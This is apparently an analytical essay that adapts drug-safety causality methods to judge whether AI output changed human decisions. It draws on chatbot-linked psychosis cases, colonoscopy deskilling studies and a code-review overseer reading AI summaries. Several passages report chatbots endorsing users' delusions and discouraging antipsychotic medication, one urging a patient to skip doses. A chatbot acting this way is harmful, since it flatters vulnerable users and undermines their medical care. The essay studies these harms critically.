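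In another case, the patient took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol before the chatbot transcript began. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, consider the drugs the more likely cause of his psychosis and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

One decision in this case is much better documented. In the emergency department, the man refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and cited a chatbot's advice. The transcript contains output discouraging the drug, so the exposure, timing and content are all consistent with the chatbot having influenced his refusal. He might have refused it anyway, since he believed he was having a spiritual awakening. He later accepted olanzapine on a psychiatric ward but refused it again in a second hospital, and Shah and Morrin don't link that refusal to a chatbot.

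The delays in these reports vary widely. The woman fell ill within a day or two of starting to use the chatbot, and the man had been behaving abnormally for about a week. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chat log began three months before she reached the hospital. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a virus, and doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. Because there is no established window for a chatbot's effect, none of these delays is evidence against the chatbot as a cause, or more than weak evidence for it.

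Reviews from 2026 leave open whether AI causes psychosis. Augustin and colleagues write that no reported case establishes that AI caused the illness, and that AI may have triggered it, amplified it or merely been drawn into it. Kahlon and colleagues say the term "AI-associated psychosis" describes an association in time and can't establish cause. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, likewise use "AI-induced psychosis" only as a working term.

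Having more cases doesn't establish causation either. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found 28 patients whose records described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. They classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 cases and as a "catalyst" of new ones in 3. But they had clinicians' notes and no chat logs, and they say their design cannot establish causation. A note that someone used a chatbot heavily while getting worse could look the same whether the chatbot was worsening the illness or the illness was driving the chatbot use.

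In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analyzed the order of 390,447 messages from 19 users. They tested for Granger causality, meaning whether delusional messages from the chatbot helped to predict the user's next messages beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. The statistical model fit significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The user's initial effect on the chatbot was about 4.5 times as strong as the chatbot's initial effect on the user, but the chatbot's effect faded more slowly and was the larger of the two after about two turns.

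This is better evidence than the order of events alone, because it accounts for where the user's own messages were already heading. Mehta and colleagues stress that it still isn't proof, since something unmeasured could influence both the user's messages and the chatbot's. For example, a user who is getting worse might hint at a delusion before stating it outright. If the chatbot picks up the hint and endorses the delusion first, its message will predict the user's next one without having caused it.

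### Influence that builds up over months

Reviewers can use timing only if the exposure and the change each have a date. Suppose an engineer reads 40 AI summaries a week. In January the engineer checks the code behind every one, but by the end of June checks only one in three. Then the engineer approves a harmful code change. The latest summary came just before the approval, but the habit of not checking formed over about a thousand earlier ones. Removing any single summary would probably have made no difference, so none of them is a cause under WHO's definition, even if together they were.

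Small influences can add up, according to a model that Mehta and colleagues fitted. They estimate that a delusional chatbot message loses more than half its influence on the user by the user's next turn, but that if one arrived at every turn, the influence would build up to about 1.7 times that of a single message. Their model covers turns in a conversation, however, and a working habit may take months to form.

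Staged disclosure can miss influence that builds up over time. An engineer who has stopped checking code may record "approve" before opening the AI's summary and "approve" again afterwards. The log shows no change because months of earlier summaries have already shaped the first answer (and perhaps weakened the engineer's skills). Angioni and Di Bello propose tracking "verification decay", a gradual decline in checking. This would reveal the trend but wouldn't establish that the summaries caused it, because the engineer's workload and knowledge of the code will also have changed over six months.

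Slow effects are also easier to miss. Karimi, Star and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset*, note that people are less likely to report drug reactions that occur after treatment ends. Case reports about AI advice would probably miss slow effects in a similar way, because an engineer who approves a bad change is more likely to remember that morning's AI summary than the hundreds before it.

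## Taking the assistant away and giving it back

A log records only what people happened to do. A reviewer can sometimes learn more by intervening, as doctors do when they stop a drug (dechallenge) or give it again (rechallenge). Both methods depend on conditions that medicines often meet but advice often doesn't.

*New-onset depersonalization–derealization syndrome following semaglutide therapy* describes a fairly clean dechallenge. A 42-year-old woman taking semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, began to have episodes of feeling detached from herself and her surroundings about a week after her second 0.5 mg dose. Over ten days, the episodes increased to three or four a day. Brain imaging, an electroencephalogram and laboratory tests showed no other cause. She stopped the drug, her doctors added no psychiatric medication, and the episodes ended within four weeks.

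If a symptom improves after the patient stops taking a drug, a reviewer can count this as evidence that the drug caused it only by making three assumptions. The first is that the effect is reversible, since stopping a tablet doesn't undo a heart attack. The second is that nothing else affecting the symptom changed at about the same time, and the third is that the drug wears off before observation ends. Rechallenge, or giving the drug again, requires the same assumptions, because a symptom can return only if it has gone away.

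It is often unclear what else changed when a drug was stopped. *Correlation versus Causation?* examined 226 reports of liver and bile-duct problems in people taking flupirtine, a painkiller. In 59 of these, nobody had recorded whether the patient took other medicines, and at least 32 of those 59 patients improved after stopping flupirtine. They may have stopped several painkillers at once, in which case their improvement doesn't show that flupirtine was the cause.

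The rechallenges in these reports are weaker evidence than they seem. Of the 14 patients with a known outcome, 13 had the problem return or get worse when they took flupirtine again, mostly without medical supervision. But those 14 are a small share of the 226, and a patient who took the drug again without trouble would have had little reason to report it.

### A depression that came back early

Alanazi and Alanazi report a planned rechallenge in *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2026). Their patient, a 54-year-old man with no psychiatric history, became depressed two weeks after his daily dose of semaglutide rose from 3 mg to 7 mg. They tracked his mood with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where 15 to 19 means moderately severe depression.

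| Week | Semaglutide | Antidepressants | PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | raised from 3 mg to 7 mg | none | 5 |
| 6 | 7 mg | none | 18 |
| 8 | 7 mg | started | 16 |
| 12 | 7 mg | continued | 6 |
| 16 | stopped | continued | 5 |
| 18 | restarted at 3 mg | continued | 5 |
| 21 | 3 mg | continued | 12 |
| 24 | 7 mg since week 22, then stopped | continued | 17 |
| 28 | none | continued | 4 |

Stopping the drug at week 16 revealed very little, since the man had already recovered on two antidepressants while still taking 7 mg. Stopping it at week 24 was more informative, because the antidepressants stayed the same and his depression score fell from 17 to 4 within four weeks.

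Alanazi and Alanazi rate the drug a "probable" cause but call the rechallenge "supportive rather than confirmatory". Their main worry is that the washout was too short. Semaglutide has a half-life of about one week, and they waited two:

share of the drug remaining = (1/2)^(weeks since last dose / half-life in weeks) = (1/2)² = 1/4

About a quarter of the drug was therefore still in his body when he restarted it. Carryover is what remains of an earlier exposure, and Alanazi and Alanazi think it may also have contributed to the rise at week 21, before the dose went up.

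A rough calculation suggests otherwise. If 3 mg a day eventually produces a drug level of 3 units and 7 mg a level of 7, he had about 1.75 units left when he restarted. Three weeks later he would have had about 2.8 units, the same as after his first four weeks on 3 mg, when his score was only 5. Something else probably raised it to 12. Expectation is one possible cause, because he knew what he was taking and had agreed to the rechallenge after a warning that the depression might return.

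Deliberate rechallenge also risks harming the patient again. Alanazi and Alanazi acknowledge that no research ethics committee reviewed their rechallenge, and that it was probably avoidable because a different diabetes drug later worked well.

### What the overseer keeps

A decision happens at one moment and is then over, more like a heart attack than a depression. Hiding the assistant's summary cannot undo an approval from two weeks ago, but the overseer's opinion of the case can change back, as can a general tendency to approve such cases.

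Even these may not change back, because the overseer can still remember the summary after it is removed from the screen. An argument has no known half-life, so nobody can calculate how long a washout should be. The knee-scan study used a washout of 14 days and the mammography study used six weeks. Either may be long enough for one scan among many, but an engineer who approved a change that then broke the payment system will probably remember it much longer.

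The overseer may also have learned something true. Suppose the overseer reads in the summary that a risky-looking function never runs in the live system, confirms this in the code and approves the change. If a reviewer later hides the summary and asks again, the overseer will still approve, even though the summary changed the decision. Skills learned with an assistant can also persist without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) followed six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI detection got better results in later colonoscopies.

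The background also shifts, partly because of the decision itself. The overseer approved the change in front of colleagues and may want to defend that choice, but a request to look again may suggest that something went wrong. By then the overseer may also know whether the change caused an outage.

The assistant may change too. The woman who believed that a chatbot could put her in touch with her dead brother went back to using it after leaving the hospital, and her delusions returned. This apparent positive rechallenge is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to her relapse, because much else had changed. Pierre and colleagues report that her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and that she had slept little because of air travel. The chatbot had also changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

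Overseers tend to keep a decision after the output is removed because of memory, learning and pride, so keeping it is only weak evidence that the output made no difference. If an overseer changes back, that is stronger evidence that the output mattered, provided the reviewer can rule out a hint or simple inconsistency as the cause.

### Hiding one output, switching off the tool, correcting a claim

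"Taking the assistant away" can mean several things, including hiding a single output. In the software case, the overseer approved a change after reading the assistant's summary and hearing from a colleague that the tests had passed. Two weeks later, with the summary hidden, the overseer went back to "block". This is a positive dechallenge for one output in one case.

How much the second review proves depends on whether the overseer still saw the colleague's message with the test results. If that message was left out too, the reviewer withdrew both possible causes at once, as the flupirtine patients may have done. If the overseer saw both times that the tests had passed, but chose "block" without the summary, the test results alone were probably not enough to get the change approved. The reviewer would also want to know how often this overseer gives different answers on the same borderline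 change when nothing is withdrawn.

Another option is to switch off the tool for a few weeks and look at decisions on new cases. The overseer's memory of a particular case then can't affect the result, but this tests the overseer's general tendency and gives no direct evidence about the original decision. Switching off the tool can also be disruptive. Balendran and colleagues warn that disabling an AI system without first trying to correct it can harm the clinical workflow around it.

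Stopping a drug or an assistant can have its own effects. *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports* studied adverse events caused by stopping a drug, and found hospitalization in 15.9% of the US cases. Similarly, an engineer who has relied on summaries for a year might block anything unfamiliar in the first week without them. Those decisions would differ from the aided ones, but they wouldn't show how the engineer worked before the tool arrived.

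A reviewer can also leave the tool in place and correct its output. The Naranjo scale allows for something like this. It asks whether the event improved when the patient stopped the drug "or specific antagonist was administered" (*Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, 2026). An antagonist blocks a drug's action, as naloxone does with opioids. If a patient starts breathing normally after naloxone, an opioid was probably the problem. Improvement after oxygen would be weaker evidence, because oxygen might help whatever the cause.

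Most corrections of AI advice are more like oxygen, in that they can change a decision whether or not the AI influenced it. If a reviewer tells the engineer, "The summary missed a bug that deletes customer data," the engineer will block the change, but so would someone who had never read the summary. A more specific correction only withdraws the AI's claim, such as "The statement that this change is safe was written about a different file." If the engineer now switches to "block", the approval probably still rested on that statement. Even this notice could make an engineer more cautious in general. The reviewer could check for that by giving the same notice to engineers who never saw the summary.

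| What the reviewer does | If the judgment changes back | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the output and asks again about the same case | The output may have mattered, or the overseer is inconsistent or took the request as a hint | The output may not have mattered, or the overseer remembers it, defends the choice or learned something true |
| Switches off the tool and looks at new cases | The tool may have influenced decisions while in use, or something else changed at the same time | The tool may have had no influence, or its effect on habits and knowledge outlasts it |
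| Retracts a claim without adding evidence | The decision probably still rested on the claim, unless the retraction made the overseer generally wary | The claim may not have mattered, or the overseer has since found other reasons |

### AI-free days in four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence on what happens when a tool is off comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI from about three months before the software's introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the share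 of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Period | Software | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | not yet installed | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | on that day | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

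The software seems helpful or harmful depending on the comparison. Detection on days with the software was 2.9 points higher than on days without it, but 3.1 points lower than before the clinics had it. The second difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier randomized trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working unaided.

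A day with the software off shows roughly what doctors who are used to it do when they don't see its output, so it is the relevant baseline for judging whether a particular output changed a decision. The months before the software was introduced are the baseline for judging the effect of adopting it, and an occasional day without it can't recreate them.

Whether the software caused the fall is much less certain. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the result. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and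 suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients were assigned to the AI-free group at random. The study also did not record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Detection fell most in the two clinics where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

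Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a less alarming explanation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study. Doctors may practice a task less once a tool does it reliably, and focus on other parts of the examination. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as hypothesis-generating.

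The software stayed in the Polish clinics throughout, so the doctors kept using it on other days. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied a complete withdrawal in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

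This share hardly changed for the six experienced doctors, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% without it. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and last phases in either group. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the tool is removed.

That would reconcile the two studies, but the Norwegian one can't confirm it. Its doctors used the tool throughout the middle phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided detection had fallen by then. The inexperienced doctors could also have improved regardless of the tool, since well over a year separated the first and last phases, and a few of them performed very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14).

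Whatever caused the Polish result, it matters for dechallenge because detection on AI-free days did not match detection before the software arrived. Removing a tool therefore need not restore the earlier state, and a reviewer who assumes it does may misjudge both the size and the direction of the tool's effect.

### A patient whose chatbot discouraged his medication

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks on paliperidone, an antipsychotic. The decision at issue was whether to take his tablets. He was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. When he raised concerns about the drug, Noah repeatedly agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

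His doctors then reduced his exposure to Noah. They worked with him on a plan to delete the chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory and limit its use to brief supervised tasks. His delusions weakened over about three months. On its own, this improvement would be a positive dechallenge.

But at about the same time, the treatment team also replaced the tablets with a long-acting injection, held weekly teaching sessions for four weeks and moved his main support to an in-person peer group. His stability "closely tracked" how reliably he had the injections, which suggests that much of it was due to the medication.

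That doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. If Noah persuaded him to skip tablets, and missing them kept him ill, a reliable injection should have made him better. The missed doses would then be a step between the chatbot and the harm, just as high blood pressure can be a step between a drug and a heart attack. His improvement suggests that missed doses kept him ill, but it is little evidence of why he missed them. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the chatbot a likely contributor and say that other reasons, such as his lack of insight into his illness, may also have contributed.

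The injection also changed how often he had to decide about his medication, from every day with the tablets to once a month. He might have been just as receptive to Noah's advice as before but had far fewer chances to act on it. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the doctors could have restricted the chatbot before starting the injections and counted the tablets he took over the next few weeks. They had good reason not to wait, since he was psychotic and not getting better.

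### Statins, placebos and empty bottles

Coincidence or expectation could easily explain the result of a single withdrawal and return. Howard and colleagues addressed both problems in people who had stopped taking statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, because of side effects. Many such patients have already done an informal dechallenge, since they felt ill on the tablets and better after stopping them.

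In *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) gave each participant 12 bottles, one for each month. Four contained a statin, four contained a placebo and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms daily in an app. According to *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, symptoms did not differ significantly between statin and placebo, and they appeared and faded in much the same way with both. James Howard made a stronger claim, reported in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, that placebo tablets also produced 90% of the patients' symptom burden.

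The symptoms were real and came and went with the tablets, but most of the effect came from taking a tablet and little from the statin in it. Doctors call this a nocebo effect, which is harm caused by expecting harm. Bridgman (2022) warns that when patients informally try a statin again, the result "may paradoxically confirm a non-existent association". The same could have happened to the man who restarted semaglutide, since he had no placebo months for comparison.

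Expectation can also matter with an assistant. An engineer who trusts the summaries may read the code less carefully whenever one appears, whatever the summary says. A drug reviewer would not blame a statin for symptoms that any tablet would cause. But if the engineer would have decided differently without a summary, the output changed the decision, even if its wording was irrelevant. A reviewer could test whether the wording matters by adding a third condition, such as a summary that looks the same but makes no recommendation.

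Howard and colleagues' trial is in effect a collection of n-of-1 trials. In an n-of-1 trial, one person goes through the same conditions several times, usually in random order, and the result applies to that person. The study protocol *Randomized double-blind personalized N-of-1 clinical trial* uses this design to study muscle cramps in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement.

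Individual results can differ from what the patient believed. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* describes two patients whose chronic symptoms were hardly affected by the tablets, although both had blamed the statin. In two others, the symptoms they remembered did not return during the trial.

### Repeating the test with new cases

The software case already has something like repeated rechallenge, because the logs show two similar reversals in the month before. But three reversals are weaker evidence than WHO's case of a patient who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after three tetanus vaccinations, because the syndrome is very rare and overseers often change their minds. If this overseer blocks 60 changes a month and later approves 5% of them for ordinary reasons, such as a passed test, we should expect three reversals a month even without the assistant.

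Planning a test in advance avoids selecting striking cases afterwards. The simplest version is a withdrawal-and-return design, in which the overseer works without the assistant's summaries for two weeks, with them for two weeks, and then repeats the cycle. Suppose the approval rates in the four periods are 60%, 80%, 61% and 79%. A background change could explain this pattern only if it coincided with every switch. If the rates are instead 60%, 80%, 76% and 81%, the overseer may have kept a habit or some knowledge from the first period with summaries.

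A fixed schedule still has a weakness, because other things may follow the same schedule. If the company releases software every four weeks, the periods with summaries might always fall just before a deadline. Randomizing the order of the periods makes such an overlap unlikely to persist.

The reviewer can also randomize case by case. The overseer would remember the original code change, so the test needs new cases that resemble it. Someone who hasn't seen the assistant's summaries could pair code changes of similar size, risk and complexity. A coin toss then decides which change in each pair comes with a summary.

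The test is safest on old or simulated changes, because approving a bad one does no damage. However, an overseer who knows it is a test may read more carefully than usual. In live clinical work, Angioni and Di Bello insist that delaying the AI's answer, even briefly, must never deprive a patient of needed support.

The reviewer should decide in advance what will count as a positive result. For example, *Rechallenge after anti-tuberculosis drug-induced liver injury in a high HIV prevalence cohort* counted a rechallenge as positive if either of two blood markers of liver injury doubled, and a panel then looked for causes other than the drug. For the overseer, the measure could be a rating from 0 (certainly block) to 100 (certainly approve).

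### Eight pairs and a coin

Suppose the overseer rates eight pairs of code changes, and every summary recommends approval. The reviewer predicts that in each pair, the change with the summary will get the higher rating. If the summaries have no effect at all, the overseer would give each change the same rating with or without one. The coin then decides whether the higher-rated change is the one with the summary, so the prediction comes true in any given pair with probability 1/2. The probability that it comes true in all eight is

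(1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4%.

The pairs don't have to match perfectly. If one change in a pair is obviously safer, the coin flip is still equally likely to assign the summary to either one. Poor matching makes a real effect harder to detect, but it doesn't make a false positive more likely.

The probability is 1/256 only if the reviewer named the direction beforehand. If eight out of eight in either direction would have counted, it doubles to 1/128. The probability of at least seven out of eight in the predicted direction is 9/256, or about 3.5%, so the test allows one exception. None of these figures is the probability that the summaries have no effect, which also depends on how plausible an effect was to begin with.

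Ratings work better here than approve-or-block decisions. If the overseer can only approve or block, both changes in a pair will often get the same answer, and a tied pair shows no direction. Three ties would leave only five pairs, and even if all five went the predicted way, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1/32.

Carryover can still interfere. If the overseer learns from the early summaries to check whether a risky function ever runs in the live system, they will apply the same check to later changes without summaries, making the two conditions more alike. Eight pairs could therefore give a mixed result even though the summaries had a real influence, especially if the summaries are good enough to learn from.

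If all eight pairs go the predicted way, the reviewer has good evidence that this assistant's recommendations can sway this overseer on changes of this kind. This answers WHO's "Can it?" question for one person. It does not establish that the summary caused the original approval, because the colleague's message might still explain it. A negative result is also limited, because an overseer who resists the summaries in a quiet test session might still have followed one at the end of a long shift.

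## Other explanations for the change, and the overseer's own account

The colleague's message, rather than the AI summary, might explain the approval, and there are other possible explanations. Drug reviewers look for other diseases and medicines, but someone reviewing a decision needs a different list. This one starts from the software case.

| Other explanation | What to check | In the software case |
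|---|---|---|
| New evidence | What the overseer learned between the two judgments | The tests had passed, according to the 10:06 message |
| A colleague's view | Whether anyone let the overseer know which answer they wanted | The message may have implied that the colleague wanted approval |
| Time pressure | Deadlines, and how many decisions were waiting | A release might have been due at 10:15 |
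| Fatigue | Hours worked, and how this overseer decides late in a shift | About the same at 10:02 and 10:09 |
| A change of policy | The dates of new rules or instructions | A new rule might allow any change that passes its tests |
| A second look | Which files the overseer reopened | The overseer had seven minutes to reread the code |
| Ordinary inconsistency | How often this overseer gives different answers to the same case | Unknown |

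Whatever explains the reversal must have differed between the two judgments. The overseer was about as tired at 10:09 as at 10:02, so fatigue alone can't explain why "block" became "approve". Fatigue could still have made the overseer more willing to accept a reassuring summary. It is a better explanation for the return to "block" two weeks later, because the overseer may have done that review on a quiet morning.

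Some of these explanations may themselves be effects of the assistant. For example, the overseer may have asked the colleague about the tests because the summary listed them as still running. The colleague's message would then be part of how the summary led to the approval, rather than a rival explanation. The same applies to a second look if the overseer went back to a particular file because of the summary. A reviewer therefore needs to find out why new evidence arrived as well as when.

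### How often experts contradict themselves

A log doesn't show ordinary inconsistency, so a reviewer has to estimate it from cases that the same person judged twice. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Jackson, Frederick and colleagues had 49 pathologists each interpret 60 breast biopsies on glass slides, then interpret them again at least nine months later. The pathologists repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of biopsies with atypia, an abnormality that falls short of cancer.

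Software professionals can be inconsistent too. Over three months, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven of them to estimate the work required for 60 tasks (*Inconsistency of expert judgment-based estimates of software development effort*, 2007). Six tasks came up twice, and the same person's two estimates for a task differed by 71% on average.

Neither figure applies directly to approving code. But the biopsy results suggest that experts contradict themselves most on borderline cases, which are also the cases where advice is most likely to change the decision. An overseer's average rate of inconsistency could therefore be far lower than the rate for cases like the one under review.

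A return to "block" can be much stronger evidence in a clear case than in a borderline one. In an invented example, a reviewer hides a summary after the overseer has made a decision. If the summary had changed the decision, the overseer returns to "block" in 80% of cases. If it had made no difference, the overseer still switches to "block" in 5% of clear cases and 40% of borderline ones. A return to "block" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16 in a clear case, but only 0.80/0.40 = 2 in a borderline one.

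People are also less inconsistent over minutes than over months, because they remember what they have just said. In the study of dog X-rays, the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results changed fewer than 1% of their answers in the same sitting, even after seeing those results. Inconsistency is therefore a weak explanation for the reversal between 10:02 and 10:09, but a much stronger one for the different answer two weeks later. It is harder to rule out that the overseer took a second look at the code and noticed something new. To find out how often that happens, researchers need a comparison group that reconsiders without the assistant.

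### Agreement without influence, and influence without agreement

An overseer and an assistant often agree because both are responding to the same evidence. Suppose each judges 90% of code changes correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The overseer would agree with the assistant on 82% of changes without seeing its output. If both tend to miss the same bugs, they will agree more often.

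An overseer who just follows the assistant would also produce a record of high agreement. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may perform well by accepting everything an accurate system suggests, although they are merely complying. Neither the agreement nor the good results would distinguish this overseer from one who works independently.

People can also be influenced by output they reject. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing about social media with an AI assistant that took one side. One participant, who disliked the assistant's positive suggestions, wanted to replace them with something "much more negative". Another saw a suggestion they disagreed with and wrote about the same topic to push back.

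The assistant may not have made any recommendation to agree with. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend an action or promote any values. Others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, those who had chatted gave more priority to personal interests relative to social ones than those who had read the list. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. This is good evidence that a conversation without a recommendation can shift what people consider important, though a change in questionnaire answers need not reverse a decision.

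### When two causes overlap

The summary and the colleague's message may both have affected the overseer's decision, although we have so far treated them as competing explanations. If we could rerun the decision with and without each of them, any of the three patterns in the table would fit what happened.

| Summary | Message | Either is enough | Both are needed | Only the summary matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
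| hidden | absent | block | block | block |
| shown | absent | approve | block | approve |
| hidden | present | approve | block | block |
| shown | present | approve | approve | approve |

The last row shows what the reviewer observed, which is the same in every pattern. To check whether the approval would have happened anyway, we compare the last row with the one above it, where only the summary is removed.

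If the summary and the message were each enough for approval, the overseer would have approved without the summary, so by this test the summary made no difference. The same is true of the message, so neither counts as a cause, although the overseer would have blocked the change if both had been missing. The test correctly shows that this approval did not depend on the company's assistant. But it is misleading if the company wants to know whether its summaries can sway an overseer, because this summary would have done so on its own.

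The answer also depends on the time being assessed. At 10:05 the overseer had read the summary but not the message. If either alone was enough to produce approval, the summary had already led the overseer to favor approval by then, which was a decision change. By 10:09 the message would have produced the same approval without the summary, so the final decision no longer depended on the summary. A reviewer should state which judgment is under investigation, and at what time.

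If the approval needed both the summary and the message, removing either one would lead to "block", so both are causes. Asking what percentage of the approval was due to the assistant makes little sense, because the summary and the message each account for the whole difference between "block" and "approve". The colleague could truthfully say that the approval depended on the summary, and the assistant's developer could say the same about the message.

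If the overseer saw the message again but not the summary in the second review, the return to "block" rules out the pattern in which either one alone is enough, provided the overseer judges consistently. To separate the other two patterns, the reviewer would have to show the summary without the message.

### The man who refused olanzapine

An assistant may have contributed to a decision even when there is a very strong rival cause. Shah and Morrin's patient, who refused an antipsychotic after consulting ChatGPT, had taken several recreational drugs, including about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms. He then slept for about five hours in total over six nights. He also had gambling debts and stress at work, and had been bereaved a few years earlier. His doctors diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic features caused by the drugs.

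The drugs and lack of sleep could explain the episode on their own. That leaves open whether the chatbot made it longer or more severe, or changed what he did during it. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied that it usually involves a loss of insight, and presented his "checking in" as a strength. In other replies, it urged him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Overall, though, the output supported his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening.

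His illness and the chatbot's advice may both have been needed for him to refuse olanzapine. If he had been well, he might have ignored the advice, and without the advice, he might have taken the drug even while ill. In that case the chatbot changed his decision without causing his illness. But his illness alone may have been enough. He refused olanzapine again weeks later, after a care plan had restricted his chatbot use, so he apparently did not need fresh advice to refuse it. By then, however, he was less ill, and he may have remembered the earlier advice.

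Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution speculative, but they also conclude that it was one of several factors that influenced his behavior and worsened his mental state. Their evidence better supports the first, more cautious statement.

The patient partly blamed the chatbot. In the emergency department he said its advice had influenced his refusal, and after recovering he wrote that technology had "amplified" his vulnerability. Shah and Morrin treat this later account as further support for their interpretation. But by then the hospital had banned ChatGPT in his care plan and taught him about the limits of AI health information, so he may partly have been repeating his doctors' explanation. His statement in the emergency department is probably better evidence of what influenced the refusal because it came before any of this, although he was psychotic when he made it.

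### What people can say about their own reasons

If a reviewer asks the overseer whether the summary made the difference, the answer may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the classic reasons for doubting such answers. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby in a store which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

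People also give credit to things that did not help. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a useless hint beforehand by twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people said the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had.

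Nisbett and Wilson argue that people rarely observe what caused their judgment. Instead, they look for a plausible cause, and sometimes they are right. In one study, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns. Of those whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said the description had increased the emotional impact, but they rated that impact no higher than did students whose version left it out. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same effect as the first group reported, which suggests that both groups relied on the same general theory.

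If this explanation is right, people should be more accurate about what influenced them when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible. An AI summary that recommends approval meets both conditions, unlike the position of a pair of stockings. Overseers may therefore be better than the shoppers at recognizing a real influence, but also more likely to name an assistant that had no influence.

The studies don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations where they expected errors. *Stranger than Fiction* also questions the stocking result, suggesting that position may have made the right-hand pair look brighter or feel softer. A shopper who said "I chose the softest" would then have given the real reason, even though that pair was no softer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that skeptics confuse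 the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that introspection concerns only the process. This may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know the cause.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favor of self-reports. Participants made 100 choices between two options, such as homes to rent, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in one with movies. A group of 147 decision scientists who were given a description of the home experiments predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

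Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers did worse than the participants, so the participants probably knew something about their own reasons that their choices did not reveal.

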